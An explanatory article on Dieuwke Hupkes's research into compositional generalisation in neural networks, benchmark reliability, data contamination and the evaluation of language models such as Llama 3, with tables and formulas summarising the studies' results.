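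Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning unchanged. The researchers invented synonyms for four functions, such as "swap_syn" for "swap", and checked whether exchanging a function for its synonym changed the network's output. In the easier version, the synonym replaced the original in a random half of its occurrences. In the harder version, it appeared in only 0.1% of the training data, always in items with a single function.

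Localism is the idea that a phrase has the same meaning whatever surrounds it, as (2 + 3) is 5 in any sum. To test it, the researchers had the networks process sequences in steps. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", a network first computed "prepend B , A", which gives A B. The researchers put its answer back into the sequence and had it compute "append C , A B", which gives C A B, and finally "echo C A B", which gives C A B B. They then compared the final answer with the one the network gave when it processed the whole sequence at once.

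Children overgeneralise when they say "goed" instead of "went". The researchers gave four pairs of functions an irregular meaning, so that "reverse echo A B C", for example, produced A B C C instead of C C B A. The score is the highest share of these exceptions to which the network still applied the rule at any point in training. A high score suggests the network had learned the rule, though a good learner should eventually get the exceptions right too.

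The percentages in the table are averages over three training runs. For substitutivity and localism, they measure how often two outputs were identical, whether or not the outputs were correct.

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, easier | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Substitutivity, harder | 60 | 58 | 90 |
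| Localism | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 68 | 79 | 88 |

All three networks did much worse on systematicity than on the ordinary task, even though the ordinary task also requires recombining functions. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that a network may learn a frequent pair such as "repeat copy" as a single operation, which works only for pairs that occur in training. They also mention a less interesting explanation. Removing the pairs left slightly fewer examples of the functions involved, so the networks may have learned those functions less well.

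The localism test supports the first explanation. A network might correctly answer "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the answer is the same, so it can't have been applying "echo" first and "reverse" second. Most such failures involved strings longer than five letters, the maximum in training. The LSTM's accuracy fell to zero above that length, while the other two networks could handle slightly longer strings. The localism scores therefore reflect how well a network handles unfamiliar string lengths as well as whether it processes locally.

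Long sequences are harder anyway, so the researchers compared the productivity results with those of networks that had seen some long sequences in training. The Transformer did worse without them, but the other two networks did about equally badly either way on sequences with the same number of functions. The Transformer's 90% on the harder synonyms is less impressive than it seems, because it includes pairs of outputs that matched because both were correct. When at least one output was wrong, the pair matched only 34% of the time. The Transformer and the convolutional network gradually learned the exceptions, while the LSTM often abandoned the rule without learning the exception.

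The researchers used one set-up for each type of network and did not tune it, so the scores are weak evidence about LSTMs or Transformers in general. They intended the five tests as a way to find out which aspects of compositionality a network has, not as a list of requirements. They left open how much these aspects matter for natural language.

### When a translator should not be compositional

By the time they took up that question, Dankers was in Edinburgh, Bruni in Osnabrück and Hupkes at Facebook. In their 2021 paper, *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, they point out that earlier tests treated language like arithmetic. But in natural language, the meaning of "dates" in "she hated bananas and she liked dates" depends on the rest of the sentence, and the meaning of "raining cats and dogs" doesn't follow from its words.

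They trained Transformers to translate from English to Dutch, some on 69 million sentence pairs, some on an eighth of that number, and some on about one million. Because a sentence can have several correct translations, they measured consistency instead of accuracy. They changed one part of the input and checked whether the translation of the rest stayed the same.

In one test, they joined two sentences with "and" and changed the first. With the full training data, changing one noun left the translation of the second sentence unchanged 92% of the time for simple artificial sentences, but only 72% for natural ones. Replacing the whole first sentence lowered these figures to 82% and 47%. In another test, they swapped British and American words such as "doughnut" and "donut". Only 63% of the natural sentences kept the same translation, and most of the inconsistent translations differed in words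 other than the swapped one. A model occasionally translated the word for the snack as "ezel", Dutch for "donkey".

Idioms produced the opposite problem. "By heart" is "uit het hoofd" in Dutch, literally "from the head", so a translation with "hart" is too literal. The researchers tracked how the models translated 20 idioms during training. The models first produced common Dutch words that had little to do with the idiom, then translated it literally, and finally began to memorise the right translation. Even fully trained models translated nearly all the idioms literally when ten random words surrounded them.

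Dankers and colleagues conclude that a good translator should translate locally when possible and use the wider context when necessary. The models could do both, but not always when appropriate. They also became more consistent with more training data, the opposite of what one would expect if compositionality allows a learner to manage with little data.

Inconsistent translations can still be correct. The researchers examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity tests, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were harmless rephrasings, 16% reflected a real ambiguity in the English and 6% were differences in formatting. The consistency scores therefore overstate how often the models went wrong. But the researchers found no sign that anything relevant in the changed words prompted the rephrasings, so they still count the rephrasings as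 a weakness in reliability.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

If compositionality has several aspects, a network's score may depend heavily on the choice of test. Hupkes checked this at Meta in the year she helped start GenBench. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared six modelling approaches on four datasets, two artificial and two written by people. They used 18 splits, different ways of dividing the data into training and test items. For each pair of splits, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the six approaches, using Kendall's rank correlation:

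$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Ignoring ties, $C$ is the number of pairs of approaches that rank in the same order on both splits, and $D$ is the number that rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The average agreement between splits was only 0.22. Retraining the same approaches on the same split gave an average of 0.76, so chance differences between training runs explain only part of the disagreement. Of the 153 pairs of splits, 10 reached the researchers' threshold of 0.7, and several of these paired a compositional split with an ordinary random one. The human-written datasets agreed better with each other (0.54) than the artificial ones did (0.22). Splits that tested the same kind of compositionality on different data agreed slightly less (0.32) than splits that tested different kinds on the same data (0.38).

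With six approaches there are only 15 pairs to compare, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation by about 0.13, and individual values are rough. Still, the overall pattern suggests that a single benchmark is weak evidence that one model is more compositional than another. PCFG SET was not among the datasets, but the rankings from SCAN, which resembles it, agreed least with the rest.

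### A prize and two objections

*Compositionality decomposed*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in 2020, won the 2025 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize. The prize goes to an outstanding paper from the preceding five calendar years and comes with $500 for the authors to share. According to JAIR, the prize committee called the study "a touchstone for research on the limits of deep learning". Bruni had already won the prize in 2017 for work on learning word meanings from text and images.

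Other researchers have criticised this kind of test. It fits pretrained language models poorly, because researchers rarely know which combinations were already in the models' training data. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) adds that the tests consider only a model's outputs, and proposes having the model generate rules and measuring how compositional they are. But these rules are also outputs, and may not describe how the model reaches its answers. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) keeps substitutivity and systematicity but tests them on English phrases. For example, a model has to recognise that "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record". The paper drops productivity, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate an unlimited ability in people or models.

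Hupkes's later work partly answers this objection. The translation tests use natural sentences and don't require control over the training data. Sun and colleagues also replaced words in three of their datasets with meaningless strings that could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The accuracy of the pretrained models dropped drastically, while that of models trained from scratch did not. This confirms that familiar words had inflated the scores. Replacing them is only a partial remedy, because the pretraining data may still have included the same sentence structures.

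Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) raise the other objection in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. They argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) were concerned with the structure of mental representations, whereas most benchmarks test behaviour. A network could pass a behavioural test by memorising or using shortcuts, or it could have the right representations and fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues also consider the systematicity test in PCFG SET weak, because each function has probably occurred in most of the relevant positions during training. A stronger test would put familiar words in grammatical positions where the network had never seen them.

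Researchers still debate the original challenge. Lake and Baroni proposed an answer in 2023, after training a Transformer on many small artificial languages so that it could work out a new one from a few examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) disputes their answer.

Hupkes and her co-authors described their five tests as behavioural from the start, so the objection applies less to their claims than to broader conclusions others might draw. The translation study and the comparison of benchmarks also measured only outputs, so they do not answer it. Her doctoral work on number agreement comes closer, because she and her colleagues changed an LSTM's internal states and saw its choice of verb change. But those experiments concerned a single grammatical feature and did not test whether a network's representations of words and phrases can be freely recombined.

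## Work at Meta on generalisation and the evaluation of language models

When Hupkes tested compositionality on artificial data, she knew exactly what each network had seen in training. Researchers can rarely know this about large language models. Much of her work at Meta concerns what researchers can still conclude from a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items.

### The trouble with random splits

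In the abstract for an April 2023 University of Bristol talk, *The (un?)importance of Generalisation in NLP*, Hupkes describes how the field came to doubt the usual random splits of data into training and test sets, then moved on to huge, uncontrolled training corpora that may contain large parts of the test data. In an abstract for the Stanford NLP Group, she writes that generalisation seems to have a clear meaning "until you start to really think about it".

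Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* how quickly scores on random splits improved. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, scores rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. But some models relied on accidental patterns. One common task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In popular datasets for this task, a negation in the second sentence often signalled a contradiction, so a model could guess many answers without reading the first sentence. A random split can't expose this because the training and test items share the pattern.

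Huge training corpora cause a different problem, contamination. If a test item is in the training data, the model may have memorised the answer. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) points out, for example, that OpenAI inadvertently included parts of the BIG-Bench benchmark in GPT-4's training data.

### A taxonomy with five axes

Hupkes and her 19 co-authors published a five-axis taxonomy, a common way to describe generalisation experiments, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023. It was the first result of GenBench, the project that also ran the workshops. The last column of the table shows how Ohmer and colleagues classified their own study, in which they asked a version of ChatGPT questions in one language, had it translate them into another, and checked whether its answers stayed the same.

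| Axis | Main values | Ohmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Intrinsic |
| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | Across languages |
| Type of data shift | Covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple | Covariate |
| Source of the shift | Naturally occurring, natural data split artificially, one part generated, fully generated | Naturally occurring |
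| Place of the shift | Training to test, within fine-tuning, pretraining to training, pretraining to test, multiple | Pretraining to test |

Researchers with a practical motivation study where people can use a model or how to improve it. Those with a cognitive motivation study whether the model generalises like a person, or use it to learn about people. Those with an intrinsic motivation test whether a model has learned the task as intended, and those with a fairness motivation test whether it works well for different groups of people. Ohmer and colleagues chose "intrinsic" because they wanted to know whether the model's understanding of a task depended on the language.

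Most of the types of generalisation are clear from their names. Structural generalisation concerns grammatical form without meaning. Domains are kinds of text, such as fiction or telephone calls. Robustness means not relying on accidental patterns like the negations in the example above.

The type of data shift has a mathematical definition. If $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right output, the probability of finding both together in a dataset is

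$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In a covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes, so the model gets different inputs but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In a label shift, only $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. In a full shift, both change. An assumed shift is one that researchers claim exists between the training and test data but do not check. The study by Ohmer and colleagues has a covariate shift because translating two sentences changes the input but not whether they mean the same thing.

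The source of the shift determines how much control researchers have. They have the least when the shift occurs naturally, as it does between languages, and the most when they generate all the data, as in the artificial task Hupkes used to test compositionality. They can also split natural data by a property like sentence length, or generate only the test items.

The last axis is the stage at which the shift occurs. Developers first pretrain modern language models on a large general collection of text and may then fine-tune them on a smaller, more specific set. Ohmer and colleagues did not train ChatGPT any further, so the only possible shift was between its pretraining data and their test.

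### What the review found

Hupkes and her co-authors used the taxonomy to classify existing experiments. The published version covers 543 papers, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary *GenBench*, and over 700 experiments, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). The longer preprint covers 449 papers and 619 experiments but gives more detailed results.

Practical motivations were by far the most common, while only 3% of the experiments were motivated by fairness. Generalisation across domains made up more than 30% of the experiments, and generalisation across languages was among the least studied types. Most experiments concerned covariate shifts, and few covered more than one stage of training. The share of assumed shifts had grown, which Hupkes and colleagues call "a movement of the field in the wrong direction". They think the main cause is the use of large training corpora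 that researchers cannot inspect.

Some experiments didn't suit their stated purpose. More than 20% of those with a practical motivation used artificially split or fully generated data, which may reveal little about how a model performs in real use. Even experiments on compositional generalisation most often had a practical motivation, although the researchers knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

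The researchers recommend that every study state its motivation and include an evaluation card, a small table that places its experiments on the five axes. They also ask for more work on fairness and on languages other than English, for tests that cover every stage of training, and for studies of whether different experimental set-ups give the same results. Hupkes, Kaiser Sun and Adina Williams did a study of this last kind when they compared compositionality benchmarks.

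For models with unknown training data, they suggest learning from experiments on people. A psychologist cannot control what an adult has heard before either, but can invent words that the person has almost certainly never conjugated. It is harder to be sure that a word is new to a language model, though researchers can sometimes search the model's training data.

The percentages cover only papers that use "generalisation" or a related form in the title or abstract. Studies of generalisation across languages often use "transfer" instead, so the review probably undercounts them. It also leaves out studies of internal representations, like much of Hupkes's doctoral work. The taxonomy does not measure how large a shift is, so an easy test and a hard one can have the same five labels.

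Hupkes and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that a model trained on an extremely large amount of English might rarely receive input very different from its training data, and so hardly need complex forms of generalisation. They don't decide whether this is true, but ask researchers who believe it about their own set-up to say so and explain why.

### Evaluating Llama 3

Hupkes faced these problems in practice when Meta developed Llama 3. She lists her role as "pretraining evaluations lead" and directs readers to section 5.1 of the technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The section covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights after pretraining, before the further training that makes them follow instructions. Besides standard benchmark results, it reports how much scores change with the format of multiple-choice questions, how the models do on questions designed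 to mislead them, and how much test material in the training data may have raised their scores.

The report gives a margin of error with many of its scores. If a model answers a share $S$ of $N$ questions correctly, the 95% margin is

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. The largest Llama 3 model scored 89.0 ± 4.8 on it after further training, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the comparison, scored 92.0 ± 4.2. The difference is about five problems, too few to be sure which model was better.

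The formula works poorly for very small tests. On an advanced high-school physics exam, the largest Llama 3 model scored 92.9 ± 13.5, a range that extends above 100%. These figures are consistent with 13 right answers out of 14. The margin is 0.0 where a model got everything right, although a perfect score on a few dozen questions does not prove that the model would never make a mistake.

### How much scores vary by chance

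These margins cover only the chance involved in which questions are in the test. Training also involves chance, because a network starts with random weights. Developers need to know how much this affects scores when they compare, for example, two collections of training data. Hupkes co-authored *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which measured this effect. The team trained ten language models with seven billion weights each, which differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved 21 snapshots of it along the way.

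They tested all the snapshots on 13 benchmarks. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over the snapshots. Steadiness is Kendall's correlation between a model's scores over time and a steady rise, so 1 means the score went up at every snapshot.

| Benchmark | Items | Final score | Spread | 95% margin | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
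| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 0.56 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 0.79 |
| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The small benchmarks, COPA and HumanEval, had the largest spreads. If one training run scores two points higher than another on HumanEval, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Madaan and colleagues observe that the spread across seeds is generally well below the margin. This comparison understates the effect of the seed, because the margin is 1.96 standard deviations and the spread is only one. For standard MMLU, dividing the margin by 1.96 gives about 0.37, less than the spread of 0.57, so the starting weights mattered more for this benchmark than the choice of questions.

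MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In the standard version, the model is given four answers labelled A to D and picks a letter. In the cloze version, it is not given the list, and the researchers check which answer's text it assigns the highest probability. The ten models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the standard version but did clearly better on the cloze version. They had apparently learned some of the answers but could not yet match them to letters.

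A larger model, with 13 billion weights, made almost no progress on the standard version until about 800 billion tokens into training, when it suddenly improved and then did better on it than on the cloze version. Fully trained large models also tend to do better on the standard version. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3, for example, scored 78.7% on it and 60.6% on the cloze version. But the two scores correlated at 0.92 across 70 models, so Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze version for experiments early in training.

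They also tried replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probabilities that a model gives to answers. Their signal-to-noise ratio, the mean score divided by its standard deviation, rose from about 7 to 124 on HumanEval and increased on every other benchmark they compared. However, a measure can have a high ratio because it hardly changes, even when the model improves. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio roughly doubled but steadiness fell from 0.74 to 0.30.

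Methods from human exams helped less. Exam designers often drop questions that fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones. Madaan and colleagues tried this with benchmark items, but it did not meaningfully reduce the variance, and they advise against relying on such methods to do so.

### When contamination raises a score

Contamination is hard to define. A test question may quote a well-known passage that appears in the training data without the question's answer, and a model may gain nothing from having seen that passage. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which Hupkes also co-authored, therefore evaluates detection methods by whether models do better on the test items those methods flag.

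Most such methods look for stretches of a test item that also occur in the training data, but they count them differently. Suppose the method looks for stretches of eight tokens. A matching passage of nine tokens contains two of these, so counting stretches gives it twice the score of a passage of eight. Counting the matching tokens gives nine against eight. An item counts as contaminated if its score is above a chosen threshold. The researchers can then estimate how much contamination helped:

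$$\text{estimated gain} = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $S_{\text{all}}$ is the model's score on the whole benchmark and $S_{\text{clean}}$ is its score on the items the method did not flag. The researchers applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they added the correct answer to the question before searching for matches.

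They found that contamination may raise scores much more than recent reports on new models had suggested, and that the effect depends on model size. The longest matching passage was a better sign of contamination than all the matches combined. Methods that searched only for long matches, or ignored passages that were rare in the training data, missed many contaminated items. Setting the threshold separately for each model and benchmark also helped.

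The Llama 3 team had applied a similar method a few months earlier, using eight-token sequences and a separate threshold for each benchmark. They estimated that contamination was widespread in HellaSwag and had raised scores considerably. About half of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, also appeared contaminated, but with almost no effect on scores. The share of contaminated items is therefore a poor predictor of how much scores are inflated.

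If easy questions are more likely to appear online, the clean items will be harder on average, and the estimated gain from contamination will be too high.

### Model judges, languages and consistency

Having people grade open-ended answers is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, including Hupkes, 2024) tested this by having 13 models grade the answers of nine others on questions where human graders largely agreed. Only the best and largest judges came reasonably close to the human grades, and even the overall scores they gave could be off by up to five points. Smaller judges could still rank the nine models fairly well, so they may be good enough for choosing between models, but not for measuring how often a model is right.

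Ohmer and colleagues evaluated a model without a grader by checking whether its answers were consistent across languages. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, in English, German and Chinese. The model translated the questions itself, so there was no obvious reason for its answers to the original and translated versions to differ. Because the translations are made anew for each test, they cannot leak into the training data beforehand, though the original questions can.

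In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences had the same meaning. It gave the same answer to 84% of the questions after translating them from English into German, and to 76% after translating them into Chinese. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. When Ohmer and colleagues translated only the instruction and left the sentences in English, agreement was still only 93% for German and 91% for Chinese. Native speakers had found the translated instructions appropriate, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

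Hupkes returned to differences between languages with Nikolay Bogoychev in *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark with 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Many multilingual benchmarks are translated from English, so they mostly test knowledge that matters to English speakers. The main questions in MultiLoKo instead cover topics locally relevant to speakers of each language. None of the 11 models tested did well, and their scores varied widely between languages. For the best models, using translated English questions instead of local ones could change the score for a language by more than 20 points. Whether the models could answer a question also depended on the language it was asked in, which suggests that they did not fully transfer knowledge between languages.

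In July 2025, Hupkes was a guest on the podcast Women in AI Research. The topics listed on its *All Episodes* page include how language models generalise across tasks and languages, and what their consistency shows about alignment, broadly whether AI systems behave as people intend. The experiments with translated instructions suggest one connection between consistency and alignment, because if a model interprets the same instruction differently in two languages, good behaviour in English is weak evidence of good behaviour in Chinese. But a consistent model isn't necessarily aligned, since it can behave badly in every language.
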